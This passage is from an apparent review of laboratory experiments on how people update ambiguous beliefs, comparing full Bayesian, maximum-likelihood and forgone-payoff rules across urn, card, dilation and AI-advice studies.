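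Now the subject learns that the ball is not green. If the subject still counts what green would have paid, the comparisons stay the same, so the choice still depends on the payoff for a colour that has been ruled out. Yellow is better by 10 to 0 when green pays nothing, and blue is better by 20 to 10 when green pays.

A subject who ignores that payoff bets on the same colour both times. Full Bayesian updating favours yellow, because yellow's conditional probability is at least 1/3 while blue's may be 0. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the distribution with no green balls, which gives blue a probability of 2/3, so it favours blue. With a constant outside value k, the choice switches from yellow to blue as k rises past 1/2, as in the earlier urn.

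Dominiak and colleagues recruited 90 people in Mannheim, nearly all students. They did not offer "indifferent" as an answer, because paying out on it would have required something like a coin flip, which some subjects might have preferred to either bet. Instead, subjects rated how strongly they liked each choice, and the experimenters dropped six who gave a rating of zero. Of the remaining 84 subjects, 46 were ambiguity-averse, 32 were ambiguity-neutral (their first two answers fitted a single distribution), and six preferred unknown chances. The ambiguity-averse subjects chose as follows after the news.

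| Bet when green pays nothing | Bet when green pays | Matching rule | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Yellow | Full Bayesian, or constant k below 1/2 | 29 |
| Blue | Blue | Maximum likelihood, or constant k above 1/2 | 6 |
| Yellow | Blue | The plan's own payoff | 6 |
| Blue | Yellow | None of these | 5 |

Among all 84 subjects, 77 per cent satisfied consequentialism and 32 per cent satisfied dynamic consistency. Random answers would have produced 50 and 25 per cent, so only the first figure is clearly above chance. The six ambiguity-averse subjects who kept both plans barely outnumber the five who followed no rule, so some of the six may have kept both by mistake.

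The payment procedure makes these results harder to interpret. The instructions explained that in questions 3 and 4 the experimenters would draw again whenever a green ball came up. Green could therefore never pay anything in question 3, even though one option was still called "yellow or green". A subject who understood this had no forgone payoff to consider and could treat the two questions as the same bet from the start. The worst-case rule favours yellow in that bet, because at least a third of the non-green balls are yellow and perhaps none are blue. The 29 subjects who chose yellow twice may just have been following the best plan for a game with redraws.

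### Full Bayesian against maximum-likelihood updating

The majority for full Bayesian updating agrees with an earlier study by Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues, *An experimental study of updating ambiguous beliefs* (2000). They described to 106 economics students an urn with 30 red balls and 60 blue or yellow ones, and an imaginary prize of 1,000 francs. After answering the two standard Ellsberg questions, the students heard that the drawn ball was not yellow and chose again between red and blue. Full Bayesian updating predicts that they would choose red, while maximum-likelihood updating predicts blue.

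The first two answers of 76 students required a set of distributions. Of these students, 55 per cent then chose red, 29 per cent chose blue, and 16 per cent were indifferent or undecided. The experimenters interviewed some students individually and had the others answer in writing. Nearly all the undecided and indifferent answers came from the written group, whose members may have understood the task less well because they could not ask for explanations.

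However, subjects who answered "red" were not necessarily using full Bayesian updating. Yellow paid nothing in this question, so an agent that uses its plan's own payoff, or any constant outside value below 1/2, should also choose red. An ambiguity-averse student who repeated the previous answer would choose red too. Dominiak and colleagues ruled out some of these explanations by adding the version in which green pays and counting only subjects who chose the same colour twice. Their 29 subjects could still have been using a low constant outside value.

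Asking subjects how much money the bet on yellow was worth to them would help distinguish these rules. Under full Bayesian updating, the bet is worth no more than a one-in-three chance of €4. With an outside value of 0, it is worth the full €4, because the distribution that determines its value is the one with 20 green balls, under which every non-green ball is yellow.

The kind of information people receive may also affect how they update. Dominiak and colleagues cite Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, who recommend maximum likelihood for learning about an urn's composition and full Bayesian updating for focusing on some of the possible draws. With the redraw, "not green" is not evidence about the composition, so subjects who keep every distribution in this task might still discard some after watching ten tosses of a coin. Cheng points to an experiment by Yucheng Liang in which people's willingness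 to discard distributions appears to vary with the event they observe, so a single label such as "full Bayesian" may not fit even one person.

### A signal that subjects actually received

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, gave subjects real information instead of asking them to imagine receiving it. A bag held 200 cards, half odd-numbered and half even-numbered. Each half contained 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, in an unknown proportion that was the same for both halves. Subjects chose a colour for an odd card and a colour for an even card, and could win €10.

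Betting on blue if the card is odd and yellow if it is even always gives 67 winning cards, because the unknown numbers cancel out. Betting on red in both cases gives 66. The mixed bet therefore has a half-percentage-point higher chance of winning, worth 5 cents on average, and is no more ambiguous.

After these choices, the subjects learned whether the drawn card was odd or even and chose again. If the card was odd, red had a known 33 per cent chance, while blue's chance could be anywhere from 1 to 67 per cent. An ambiguity-averse subject who ignores even cards now switches to red, but one who counts what yellow would have won on an even card stays with blue, because blue on odd cards and yellow on even cards still guarantee 67 winning cards together.

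This design tests forgone payoffs more cleanly than the urn does. "Odd" had a probability of 1/2 under every distribution, so maximum-likelihood updating discards no distributions and a constant outside value cancels. All the constant rules therefore predict red, as do full Bayesian updating and maximum-likelihood updating. Only the rule that uses the plan's own payoff as the outside value predicts blue.

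Of the 157 subjects, 73 per cent satisfied consequentialism and 66 per cent satisfied dynamic consistency. Among the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 26 per cent violated consequentialism and 47 per cent violated dynamic consistency. But 43 of the 157 had chosen red for both odd and even cards, the worse bet, and could then satisfy both conditions by choosing red again. If these subjects do not count as dynamically consistent, the dynamically consistent share falls from 66 to 39 per cent overall, and to 18 per cent among the ambiguity-averse.

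The most informative group is the ambiguity-averse subjects who initially chose the mixed bet. After the signal, 17 of them switched to red and four kept their plan. Few of them counted the forgone payoff, though the group is small and subjects lost little by making the wrong choice. Bleichrodt and colleagues reply that careless choices would have looked random, and they found no sign of that. They say they did not raise the penalty for choosing the known colour because a larger one would have led some ambiguity-averse subjects to choose as if they were neutral.

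To test consequentialism, they compared each subject's choice after the signal with a choice from a separate bag of 100 cards, which another participant had filled. This test also assumes that subjects expected the two participants to fill their bags the same way. A subject who did not could fail the test without caring about forgone payoffs.

About a third of the ambiguity-neutral subjects in both experiments (11 of 32 in the Mannheim experiment) violated at least one of the two requirements, although Bayes' rule satisfies both. Some apparent choices between update rules may therefore reflect confusion about conditional bets.

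Subjects in the card experiment also did not know that they would get a second choice, so the results cannot distinguish people who fail to foresee that they will abandon a plan from people who foresee it and adjust. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity*, another experimental study, makes this distinction by sorting subjects into resolute types, who carry out their plans; naive types, who do not foresee their reversals; and sophisticated types, who foresee them. It rejects Bayesian updating for more than half of its subjects.

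### Messages that may be false

Dilation gives a different test, because several rules predict that people will value a bet less whatever message they receive. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, ran this test with 91 Princeton undergraduates. A subject could win $20 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. A message then named the ball's colour, but whether it was true depended on a chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition. Shishkin and Ortoleva measured the bet's cash value to each subject before and after the message.

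The task resembles the earlier example of a fair coin and an unreliable instrument. An ambiguity-averse subject should therefore value the bet less after either message under full Bayesian updating, maximum-likelihood updating or any constant outside value. Of the 35 ambiguity-averse subjects, only 31 per cent lowered their valuation, while 57 per cent did not change it and 11 per cent raised it. Subjects with stronger ambiguity aversion were no more likely to change their valuation. Shishkin and Ortoleva reported the same lack of change in the 2023 journal version.

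These subjects may have followed a plan. An ambiguity-averse subject can plan to bet on red whatever the message, which gives a known 1/2 chance of winning. An agent that assigns excluded outcomes the payoffs its plan would have given will keep to that plan after the message arrives. This result seems to support counting forgone payoffs, while the urn and card experiments suggest that most people ignore them.

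But the subjects may have disregarded a message that could only make the bet look worse. They did not disregard all messages, since about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects changed their valuation when the urn itself had an unknown composition, and more raised it than lowered it.

Ignoring unhelpful news would also fit the card experiment. A subject who ignored whether the card was odd or even would compare 66 red cards with an unknown number of blue ones in the whole bag, and would choose red. Most of the ambiguity-averse subjects did choose red after giving up the mixed bet. Counting forgone payoffs explains only the message experiment, so the evidence favours selective attention, but neither experiment tested it directly.

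*A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information* (Tang, 2020) offers an update rule that produces the same result without forgone payoffs. For each possible colour of the ball, the agent finds the highest probability that any distribution gives to the message and uses it as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The message "red" is most likely for a red ball if messages are usually true, and for a ball of the other colour if they are usually false. When the bag is equally uncertain in both directions, the two likelihoods are equal, so the probability of red stays at 1/2.

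The two figures come from different distributions, so the resulting belief may not match any distribution that full Bayesian updating would produce. The rule also gives the agent a single belief, so it doesn't explain why 59 per cent of the subjects who preferred unknown chances valued the bet more after the message.

A more recent experiment also failed to find the predicted fall in value. Wada and Kato (2024), in *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, asked 66 students in Japan to price bets worth 1,500 yen, one on an urn with known proportions and another on an urn with unknown proportions. The students then imagined that someone had drawn a ball from an urn of the unknown kind and put it back, and priced a bet on the next draw. The theory predicts that ambiguity-averse students will lower their price whichever colour was drawn. Instead, the students who had priced the unknown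 urn lowest relative to the known one tended to raise their price the most.

This relation is weak evidence against dilation, because the price of the unknown urn enters both comparisons. A student who stated too low a price for it would look ambiguity-averse and also seem to raise the price afterwards. The prediction also assumes that the first draw gives no information about the second, but a person who sees a blue ball drawn from an unknown urn has good reason to expect more blue. In the study, 36 students gave different prices after blue and after white, and their answers fitted the theory less often than those of the other 30, by 25 to 60 per cent. Wada and Kato then ran a second experiment with real draws, in which ambiguity-averse subjects again tended to raise their prices. More participants reported confusion after the second draw than after the first, which Wada and Kato take as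 an indirect sign that ambiguity had grown.

In all these tasks, the experimenter described the possible sources of the evidence, but people often get advice without such a description. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied this case with 377 people in the United States, who judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. The participants stated a probability, saw an AI system's recommendation of "over" or "under", and could then revise it. Only one of the two groups received details of the system's accuracy.

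In both groups, participants hardly changed their answers when the recommendation confirmed a confident judgement, and changed them most when it contradicted one. A distorted version of Bayes' rule predicts the largest changes near the middle of the scale, and it fitted the average responses worse than two rules that do not use likelihoods. The experiment does not show which distributions people keep, because each participant reported a single probability, and Kovach and colleagues state that they did not design it to test models with several probabilities. But it suggests that some subjects in the laboratory experiments above may have had no set of likelihoods in mind when they received news of unknown reliability. If so, none of the update rules describes how those subjects reached their answers.
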